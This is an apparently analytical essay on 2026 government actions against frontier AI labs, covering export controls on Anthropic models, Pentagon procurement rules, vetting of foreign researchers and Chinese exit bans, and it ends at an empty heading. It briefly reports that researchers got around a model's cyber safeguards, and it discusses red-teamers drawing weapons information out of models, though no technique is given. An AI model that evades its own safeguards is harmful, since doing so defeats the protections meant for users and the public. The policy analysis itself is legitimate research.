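Before the deadline, staff at Google and OpenAI circulated an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which several hundred people signed. It asked their executives to stand with Anthropic and refuse the same two uses. The letter addressed the weakness in Anthropic's position, that Hegseth could replace it with a competitor. He would have found it much harder to punish a refusal by every leading lab.

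The companies' executives did not take a joint position. Other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the deadline, and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

In California, 38 people from major AI companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They warned that the punishment would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand how AI could be catastrophically misused. Lin cited the brief when she found that the government's actions would deter people from speaking. In Washington, OpenAI and Google employees filed briefs in their personal capacities on 13 March and in April, but the court ruled for the Pentagon.

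These employees defended a competitor at some risk to their relations with their own managers. Signing a letter or a brief was a way of speaking out, but it didn't change their work. A lab that has signed an "all lawful uses" contract can still assign an engineer who signed the letter to a military project. The refusal that mattered in February came from a company's chief executive, who could withhold the product.

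### A general rule in NSPM-11

In June, Trump turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires them to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. They must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. According to Fudan University, the Council on Foreign Relations has linked this clause directly to the Anthropic dispute.

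Under Section 3(b), agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. This includes work as a subcontractor. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, for purposes such as testing or sharing intelligence about threats, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects officials to write the memorandum's policies into government contracts.

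The aim is reasonable, since an army cannot depend on a system that a company could switch off during a battle because of a commercial dispute or a change of mind. Alongside the rule, the White House barred unlawful surveillance and ordered an update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. It also wants agencies to buy from several suppliers, which would reduce any one company's leverage without compelling anyone.

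The memorandum's effect depends on what counts as a capability to "prevent use", and it does not distinguish between remote off-switches, trained refusals and bans on certain uses. If the phrase means a remote off-switch, Anthropic's military models already complied, since Lin found that the company had no access to them after delivery. If it also covers refusals that a developer has trained into a model, labs might have to remove safeguards before they could sell to the military. A ban on using the model for certain purposes gives the company a legal claim but no physical means of stopping anyone.

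Even the narrow reading would hamper safety work. Suppose an evaluator discovers, a month after delivery, that a model confidently misidentifies targets in dusty conditions. Her lab could warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, but could not withdraw the model or change it without approval. Similarly, when an aircraft maker finds a fault in a fighter, the air force decides whether to ground it. That arrangement works when the warning reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to stop flights.

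The memorandum places no duty on the evaluator, and she could still resign. But her managers would know that repeated attempts to restrict a delivered model might look like a "pattern of conduct" and lose the company its government work, so they might be slower to pass on her warning.

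## The June 2026 export order that locked out foreign staff

The export order of 12 June 2026 restricted who could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it shut out some of the company's own employees because of their citizenship. By contrast, an order under the Defense Production Act would have specified what Anthropic had to supply and left its staff free to resign. The export order relied on a decades-old legal idea, under which a conversation with a Canadian or Chinese citizen in a San Francisco office can count as an export to Canada or China. The government had never before used that idea to control access to an AI model.

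### Deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover knowledge as well as goods. An engineer who emails the design of a controlled machine tool to Beijing has exported it, and explaining the design to a Chinese colleague in Ohio may also be an export. The law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so a researcher born in Shanghai who later became Canadian counts as Canadian.

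A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (green card holder), or a protected refugee or asylee. An engineer on an H-1B visa is a foreign person even after years in California.

In these rules, technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An employee releases it by revealing it, for example by showing someone a drawing, explaining a process or handing over source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department explained in 2016 that letting someone see an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also doesn't cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

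American universities employ many foreign scientists without export licences, largely because of the fundamental-research exclusion. Export regulations do not cover the results of research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no commercial or security restrictions on doing so. At a frontier lab, the exclusion could cover an alignment method that staff plan to publish, but not the weights of an unreleased model or a test result that managers want to keep secret.

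Where the exclusion does not apply, an employer may need a licence before a foreign employee sees controlled technology. Each application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials use to judge whether the technology might reach someone who should not have it. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work until the licence arrives. Exceptions let employers release some technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains.

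Companies that handle a lot of controlled technology usually write a technology control plan, which sets out which staff may access the technology and how the company screens them. Commerce officials expect the plan to cover management's commitment, physical and information security, screening, training and self-checks. A log of who opened which file may be enough in an aircraft factory, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. Just Security therefore recommends that labs also log prompts and answers.

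### From the letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks, and Anthropic sold it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

The Commerce Secretary's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private, without writing a general rule. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

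Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He also threatened civil and criminal penalties. Someone who wilfully breaks the export control law can go to prison for up to 20 years, compared with one year under the DPA.

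Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers that night. Froman observed in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that Americans lost access to a product they were still legally allowed to use.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but he left Fable 5 restricted. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which the company had thought safe enough to sell to the public. Officials may have worried more about Fable 5 because far more people could use it.

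On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company promised the government. Anthropic will give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and its staff will help test them. It will report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide teams and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Some of this extends nearly two years of earlier testing with the government. Anthropic will also assign some of its safety staff to "shared government priorities", although it still chooses whom to assign.

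### Two accounts of the order

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials about it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration then asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and officials reluctantly imposed the controls. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quoted another senior official who blamed the company's response to the warning. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, possibly within a few weeks.

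There may have been another reason for the order. According to a person familiar with the decision, cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the bypass.

Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. It said the government had offered only spoken evidence, and that the model had found minor software flaws that were already known. After further tests, the company reported that less capable models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also stops harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards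 were extremely strong.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about how dangerous this bypass was, because it described its comparison with other models and the government published no comparable evidence. But officials had to decide before most of those tests had been run. They had a warning from a company that knew the product well, and a developer who, by their account, would not withdraw it. Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A short pause would have been easy to defend if the law had provided for one.

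Neither account explains why Anthropic's foreign employees had to lose access. If officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access, they had reason to investigate how, but hardly to shut out every Canadian and Briton on the staff. Hegseth used the order to celebrate his February break with Anthropic, while Sacks denied that the earlier dispute had played any part.

### An untested legal theory

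Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lawyers largely accepted the idea of an is-informed letter, but this one was unusually broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration dropped that rule.

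The department had also written in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no software or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. The letter also covered the whole world, while the military-intelligence provision applies only to a list of countries.

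The government has two plausible replies. A foreign company can train its own model on millions of Claude's answers, a method called distillation, so access to the answers might amount to access to the technology. A single answer might also count as technology if it helps someone develop a controlled item, such as certain cyberattack tools.

The Harvard Law Review essay is sceptical of the distillation argument. Programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The argument about single answers is stronger, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled items that their answers might help produce.

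The order had a much stronger legal basis for Anthropic's own staff than for its customers. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that weights are the clearest case of controlled technology in an AI model. Customers never receive the weights, but some employees work with them directly. A court could therefore have freed the customers from the order and left foreign engineers who handle weights locked out, even though those engineers had the least part in the dispute.

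On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions. They asked whether he had followed the consultation and public-notice process in section 4817, what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether other companies' models could do the same things, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

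Five days later, a customer asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It argued, among other things, that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the export law. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

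The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the company no longer needed most of what it had asked for. The court does not appear to have ruled, and a judge might well dismiss the case as moot. The government can therefore use the same legal theory again without having defended it in court.

### Four researchers at one lab

The table compares four people who work for Anthropic in San Francisco. The last column assumes that the government has issued no special order.

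| Researcher | Under the June order | Under ordinary export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Indian red-teamer with a green card | Keeps access | Keeps access |
| Canadian alignment researcher on a work visa | Loses both models on 12 June; regains Mythos 5 on 26 June and Fable 5 on 30 June | Keeps access to most work; may need a licence for some technology |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa who runs biological-weapons evaluations | Same as the Canadian | May use models generally; may need a licence for the evaluations or have to leave them |
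| American evaluator | Keeps access | Keeps access |

A manager who relied on the news that evening could easily have locked the red-teamer out by mistake. Anthropic's statement referred to foreign nationals, a phrase that normally includes Indian citizens with green cards, and some news reports said that only US citizens could use the models. But the legal term in Lutnick's letter, "foreign person", does not cover permanent residents. American law also generally forbids employers to treat permanent residents worse than citizens unless the export rules require it.

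The June order was far harsher on the Canadian than the ordinary rules, because it removed the usual distinction between friendly and hostile countries. He could still resign or complain in public, subject to his contract, but neither would have restored his access. He lost part of his job because his employer, not he, had refused a request. His visa may also depend on that job, so a long lockout could have threatened his right to live in the United States.

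The Chinese evaluator has more to fear from the ordinary rules. He got Mythos 5 back on the same day as the Canadian, but his usual work may produce information that the export rules restrict. Some weapons information falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on military technology, and the department's policy is to refuse licences under those rules for Chinese citizens. His lab might therefore have to take him off the evaluations permanently, and any other American lab would have to consider doing the same.

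An American employee would have kept her access in San Francisco, but perhaps not on a trip to London. Lutnick's letter required a licence for exports to any destination as well as to any foreign person, and under the government's theory, logging in from abroad could be an export. Anthropic did not say in its two statements whether American employees kept using the models internally. If they did, they would have had to take over their foreign colleagues' work.

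### Dangerous-capability tests

An evaluator testing a model for biological-weapon risk tries to get a dangerous answer from it. If she succeeds, the answer may be controlled information, and her lab may have released it to her. She often works with unreleased models with fewer safeguards than the public versions, which makes such an answer more likely. The lab cannot always know in advance whether the answer would fall under the Commerce Department's rules or the stricter arms rules.

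Other safety researchers rarely have this problem. Tests of whether a model flatters users or lies about its mistakes are unlikely to produce anything export officials care about. A cautious lawyer would therefore remove foreign staff from chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tests first. Just Security expects this to affect certain weapons evaluations rather than access to models in general.

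There is good reason to restrict these jobs, because a person who can extract weapons information from an unprotected model could do great harm, and only a few people need that ability. But the teams are small. If two members of a five-person biology team were Chinese citizens, the rule would remove 40 per cent of the team while barely affecting the rest of the company. The lab could not quickly replace them, because few people know both biology and how to test a model.

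Nobody has publicly documented a test that Anthropic delayed or dropped because of the June order. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might shut out the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. The company still produced its new filter within the two and a half weeks, so the lockout did not prevent the repair. It has not said how many foreign employees would otherwise have worked on the filter, or whether their help could have sped it up.

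The clearest documented harm was to external testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a leading government tester of frontier models, lost access to the two models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web. In September Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners without letting the institute test it first. Anthropic had given similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

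Nobody has shown that the June order caused that decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that the British institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that the European Union's cyber security agency began to test Mythos 5 in September. Still, a lab that once needed a licence for foreign access has a reason to grant it more slowly. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that Washington's policy reversals were undermining AI safety worldwide.

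Some people who fear advanced AI, perhaps including some of Anthropic's own safety staff, might have welcomed the order. The policy analyst Dean Ball speculated in Fortune (2026) that they might hope it would slow AI development. The order took two products off the market for less than three weeks, but it did not ban Anthropic or its competitors from training new ones.

### Barring foreign staff or vetting them

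Before the June letter, administration officials had floated a broader ban that would have barred foreign employees of all American labs from frontier models. They dropped it from a 2 June executive order after companies objected. Just Security attributes this account to The Information, a technology news site.

Such a ban would affect a large part of the workforce, though nobody knows exactly how large. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of the leading labs' technical staff at up to 70 per cent.

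The export rules do not treat naturalised citizens and permanent residents as foreign persons, even though they are foreign-born. Graylin and Rosenwasser's conclusion that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most of the labs' engineers out of their own models therefore does not follow. Individual labs do not publish how many foreign persons they employ. The share who would lose access is probably well below 70 per cent, but a lab that lost even a fifth of its researchers would struggle.

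The risk of theft is real. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems. While still at Google, he had spent months in China and founded a start-up there. A ban based on nationality would have kept him out, but a proper check on his travel and business interests might have done so too, without excluding his foreign colleagues.

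Just Security proposes graded checks of this kind. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Anyone who uses unreleased models or runs weapons or cyber tests would face questions about travel, business ties and contacts in certain countries. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting.

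California law complicates the strictest checks on employees. An employer who hires an outside firm to investigate an employee must usually describe the inquiry, get written permission and let the employee ask for a copy of the report. A witness told a Senate committee that companies could not run serious counterintelligence checks if they had to show people the results. Trump's NSPM-11 may offer a way around this, because it allows agencies to help AI companies with vetting. The government could recommend whether a lab should grant access without sharing its secret information.

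Graded vetting would be much fairer than excluding everyone with the wrong passport, as Britain did when it kept Frisch and Peierls out of radar work. But its fairness depends largely on what counts as a suspicious contact. The arms regulations mention regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals. A Chinese researcher who visits his parents every New Year and phones them on Sundays does both. If screeners gave those habits much weight, graded vetting would exclude most Chinese citizens anyway. A researcher who lost access on a secret recommendation would also have little chance to correct a mistake.

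The critic Gary Marcus predicted on social media that the order would probably persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return to China, Fortune reported. Nobody has yet published figures showing whether they did. The effect might appear slowly and be hard to trace, since a student in Beijing who decides not to apply to an American lab leaves no record of that decision.

### Emil Michael's threat

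In October 2026 Emil Michael said that the government could use export controls to keep uncooperative AI companies in line. Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, had become a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, responsible for relations with the labs. He pointed out that the government had already restricted exports of encryption and foreign nationals' use of certain technologies. He also described the June order as proof that officials would act, saying that Anthropic refused to withdraw a model and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

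Encryption is a less comfortable precedent than Michael suggested. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish his own encryption program. He sued, and several judges held that the First Amendment protected his source code as speech. The government relaxed its rules before the courts reached a final decision. A scholar who wanted to publish safety research containing code could make a similar argument, but an engineer who wanted to use a lab's secret model could not easily do so.

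The threat makes foreign staff less secure even if the government never carries it out. Vetting is meant to establish whether an employee can be trusted, but a Canadian who passes every check could still lose access because his chief executive had quarrelled with the White House. His American colleagues might also hesitate to urge their managers to refuse a government request if they thought he would lose his access as a result. A government that wants labs to withdraw dangerous models quickly would do better with a power to order their withdrawal after hearing the evidence. Amodei himself had called for such a power days before the letter.

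### The 2022 rule on Americans' work

Export controls can also restrict how Americans use their skills. The October 2022 licence rule for work on advanced chips in China applied to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they lived. Like the letter to Anthropic, it relied on the Commerce Department's power to inform people that they need a licence, but the department published this notice and addressed it to millions of people.

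The rule could apply even if no American product was involved, so an American engineer using Dutch machines and Chinese designs at a Chinese factory would still need a licence to help. The restriction took effect within a week. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. In 2023 the department exempted many Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so the rule then mainly affected those working for Chinese firms.

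The government made it unlawful for these engineers to do some jobs without permission, but it did not force them to do any particular job. They were free to resign, but not to use their skills wherever they wanted. The green card that would have preserved the Indian red-teamer's access to Fable 5 would also subject her to a rule of this kind.

The security argument for the rule is strong, because an experienced engineer can help a foreign chip maker more than a crate of equipment can. The department has not issued a similar rule for work at Chinese AI labs. If it did, an American alignment researcher who wanted to help a Chinese lab detect deception in its models might need a licence, even though this help could make people in both countries safer. The department could avoid that by exempting safety work, but it would have to decide which research makes a model safer without also making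 it more capable.

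## Bans on leaving: Qian Xuesen and China's AI researchers

The 2022 chip rule left American engineers free to travel to China but restricted the work they could do there. A state can also keep skills in the country by barring researchers from leaving. The United States did this to Chinese scientists in the early 1950s, and China has begun to restrict its own AI researchers' foreign travel.

### Qian Xuesen

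Qian Xuesen came from China to the United States as a student in 1935 and became one of the country's leading rocket scientists. He worked at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 he went to Germany as an Army colonel to question rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun.

On 6 June 1950 the Army withdrew Qian's security clearance. The FBI suspected that he had belonged to a Communist group in Pasadena before the war, which he denied. Two weeks later he announced that he would resign from Caltech. He told Dan Kimball, the under secretary of the Navy, that he wanted to settle family matters in China and then come back. Kimball referred him to a lawyer but did not want him to go.

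Immigration officials ordered Qian to stay in the country. Customs officers seized the belongings he had packed, including papers with secrecy markings, but officials later found nothing classified among them. He spent two weeks in detention. In April 1951 the immigration service ruled that he was subject to deportation but forbade him to leave Los Angeles County without permission.

The power to hold Qian came from the Passport Control Act of 1918, which let the president control the departure of foreigners. Congress amended the act in 1941 and replaced it with a similar immigration law in 1952. Foreigners did not need an exit permit, so officials had to issue a restraining order against each person they wanted to keep, according to *Despatch 2 from Geneva*, Johnson's account of what he told Chinese negotiators in August 1955. The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy put the number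 of Chinese held for their technical skills at about 150, while the Wilson Center gives roughly 175 scientists and students.

Officials hoped that Qian's knowledge would go out of date while they held him. They could reasonably expect this of his knowledge of particular rockets, since he no longer had access to secret work and the technology was changing quickly. But they had little reason to expect his general ability to decline. He went on working at Caltech and in 1954 published *Engineering Cybernetics*, a textbook on automatic control, which is useful for missile guidance.

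### The terms of Qian's release

In 1955 a letter from Qian asking for help reached Chen Shutong, a senior Chinese politician. That August, American and Chinese diplomats began talks in Geneva about the citizens each side was holding. China freed 11 American airmen as the talks opened, and on 3 August the United States revoked Qian's restraining order. According to the US State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva*, he was the last person under such an order, and the others had ended by 24 March.

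Many accounts describe this as an exchange of Qian for the airmen. But the telegram's instructions were for the American negotiator to say that each Chinese citizen's return depended on that person's own wishes, not on any agreement in Geneva. The timing makes a bargain more likely than the telegram suggests. Qian sailed from Los Angeles on 17 September.

China did not accept that the problem was over. On 7 August the PRC Foreign Ministry (1955) told its negotiators to cite Qian's letter as evidence that Chinese students still had trouble leaving. It wanted India to look after the students' cases. According to the US State Department's *Telegram 354 from Geneva*, the Chinese negotiator Wang Bingnan complained that immigration officers and the FBI questioned people who applied to leave about their politics, and that others did not apply for fear of being questioned.

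Only 39 of the roughly 150 people the committee counted had left by the end of 1955. Wang's explanation may account for some of those who stayed. Others probably had jobs and families in the United States and never wanted to leave. Still others may have wanted to leave in 1951 but later settled down, in which case the orders achieved their purpose. The figures don't separate these groups, but the government clearly restricted many people who would have stayed anyway.

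Qian became the first director of the Chinese defence ministry's missile academy and led the development of the Dongfeng missiles and the space programme. Kimball later called Qian's treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, reportedly said that getting Qian back had by itself made the Geneva talks worthwhile. In 1999, a congressional committee repeated allegations that Qian had been a spy. Nobody has proved them, and most historians treat the case as a loss that the United States brought on itself.

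That judgement combines two decisions. Withdrawing the clearance probably did more to send Qian to China, because it ended much of his work and humiliated him. Stopping him from leaving was easier to justify at the time. The Korean War began less than three weeks after he lost his clearance, and Chinese troops were fighting Americans by the end of the year. But China did not start a serious missile programme until 1956, so the five-year delay may not have set its missile work back much. China also had Soviet advisers and sample missiles in the late 1950s, and might have built missiles without Qian, though probably more slowly.

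American immigration regulations still let officials stop a foreigner from leaving if an enemy or potential enemy could use the person's technical or scientific training against the United States. The rule could apply to a Chinese citizen who works at a frontier lab in San Francisco, but not to an American colleague, who has further protection under the Supreme Court's passport rulings.

### Travel approvals for Chinese AI staff

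In March 2025, Chinese officials reportedly began by advising leading AI executives to avoid the United States because they might leak data, have technology stolen or receive job offers, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. The original Wall Street Journal report did not describe an outright ban. Around the same time, The Information reported that some staff at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of widely used open models, had been asked to hand over their passports.

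On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported a stricter rule, under which selected staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval for foreign trips. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need approval. Bloomberg's full report, carried by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), says that officials choose people by their importance to the country and not just by their rank or employer. Those chosen include founders, researchers and executives. Bloomberg's sources could not say how far down a company the restrictions go or which roles officials might add.

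China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies. According to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), the focus on AI and the extension to private firms are new. Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies now also need permission, even for short trips, and that officials plan to add more people over time. It was unclear whether the rule applied to the families of everyone on the list.

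No official has publicly confirmed the list. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May, and both of Bloomberg's reports rely on unnamed sources. The reports are consistent with each other and with older Chinese practice, so the basic account is probably right, but some details are less certain. Bloomberg's May article mentions employers holding passports only at state enterprises, while The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites Bloomberg for a wider practice of researchers handing their passports to employers.

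### The founders of Manus

Exit bans on two start-up founders are better documented, though the main details again come from unnamed sources. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials investigated the sale and barred two of its co-founders from leaving China. In April 2026, the officials ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

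By August Manus was preparing to operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Beijing then planned to lift the travel ban on its founders, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Executive Digest's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). The Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* adds that Xiao Hong, the chief executive, had told staff he expected to return to Singapore soon, and that regulators had promised not to disrupt the company once it separated from Meta.

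The founders' freedom to travel therefore seems to have depended on a corporate sale that they could not reverse alone. Whatever officials intended, the ban gave both men a strong reason to help undo the sale. Moving a company abroad may also become harder. According to The Jerusalem Post, rules from June 2026 let the State Council, China's cabinet, review overseas investments and asset transfers on security grounds and order investors to sell their shares.

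### What Chinese law allows

Article 12 of the main statute, the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012, lets departments of the State Council stop a citizen from leaving if they decide that the person might endanger national security or interests. On 31 July 2026 Premier Li Qiang issued a more detailed regulation, which took effect on 15 September. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) gives its aims as standardising border management, protecting travellers' rights and safeguarding sovereignty, security and development interests.

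Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism, 2026) lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar a citizen from leaving if the person has broken technology export rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit for these bans, whereas bans for endangering national security while abroad last from six months to three years after the person returns.

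Article 4 applies to anyone who breaks the export rules. It does not name any industry, although Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, writes that the restrictions specifically target batteries, rare earths and AI. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that officials may not use article 4 against someone merely because of their occupation or employer, and that the regulation does not create a general system of exit approval.

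If they are right, article 4 cannot justify the list Bloomberg described, because people are on it for their importance, not for breaking a rule. Article 12 of the older law is a more likely basis because its wording is broad. Some of the approvals may also be internal arrangements between agencies and companies. The two lawyers explain that border officers can stop a public official who breaks an employer's travel rules only if a competent authority has formally banned the official from leaving. It is not publicly known whether officers would stop an AI researcher who came to the airport without approval, but the uncertainty would deter most researchers from trying.

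Article 6 offers some protection by requiring officials to tell a banned person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision and how to challenge it. They may withhold all of this if telling the person could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could easily invoke that exception in the field of AI. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian says that outsiders will learn how China uses its wide powers only from actual cases.

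### Pay, offers and refusal

Suppose an alignment researcher at Alibaba in Hangzhou earns 3 million yuan a year and a London company offers her 6 million. If she can move next month, Alibaba has to come close to the offer or give her something else she values, such as time for her own research. If she is on the list, the London company has to wait for an approval that may never come, and will probably hire someone else. Alibaba then only has to match what Tencent, ByteDance or another Chinese company would pay.

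Competition between Chinese companies still protects the salary of a researcher who is banned from leaving China, and it lets her refuse some requests. If her manager wants to skip a safety test to save money, she can resign and look for a more careful employer in Beijing. Resigning helps much less if the request comes from the government, because every Chinese employer is under the same government. She could leave AI, but she could not take her skills to a country that would let her work as she thought right. Pyotr Kapitsa was in a similar position after the Soviet Union stopped him from returning to Cambridge.

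The family rule also discourages researchers from staying abroad after an approved trip. Without it, a researcher with permission to attend a conference in Vienna could stay there and send for her husband and son later. If they also need approval to leave, she will probably come home. The rule may therefore work well, but it restricts people who have no secrets and have done nothing wrong.

A list based on importance also gives young researchers a reason to leave before they are important enough to be on it. Bloomberg said in May that ambitious engineers might have to choose between staying in China and going abroad early in their careers. A Chinese doctoral student in California faces a similar choice, because going home for a good job could mean giving up the freedom to leave again. If she stays in California, an order like the one of June 2026 could lock her out of her lab's models. Damien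 Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects limits on skilled workers to do more damage than China's tighter controls on money, according to Prior.

These are predictions, and nobody has published figures showing that more Chinese researchers have left early, turned down jobs at home or accepted lower pay since May. Many also want to stay, because Chinese companies offer well-paid work on strong models, close to family. The restriction has little effect on these researchers' decisions until they object to something.

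### International safety meetings

Exit controls could also keep Chinese researchers away from safety meetings abroad. In the best-known example, which predates the approval rule, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned down an invitation to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, according to The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. His absence is weak evidence, since company founders decline invitations for many reasons.

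No one has published a count of Chinese lab staff at safety meetings before and after May 2026, and no study of joint papers isolates the effect of the approvals. Papers published this autumn mostly reflect work that began before the report. A fall in joint work would also be hard to attribute to the approvals, because Western governments refuse visas to some Chinese scientists and export rules make companies on both sides cautious. Chinese agencies might readily approve safety trips, which would fit their government's public support for international cooperation on AI, but they have released no figures on how many requests they approve.

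The likely harm depends on who stays in China. Senior professors have done much of the speaking for China at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists meet. The approval rule affects company employees, who know which tests they ran on a model, which safeguards failed and what they changed before release. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so foreign researchers can run their own tests, but the weights don't show what the developers tried and abandoned.

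Organisers can hold meetings in China, as the Dialogues did in Shanghai in July 2025, but some foreigners may hesitate to go. Prior reports that the US State Department warned Americans in September 2026 about Chinese exit bans imposed without a fair and transparent process. Video calls are easier to arrange, but they carry a legal risk. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access or even a conversation could transfer controlled technology abroad. An engineer might need a lawyer's approval before explaining how users broke a model's safeguards, and a mistake could now lead to a travel ban with no fixed end.

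### The case for keeping researchers at home

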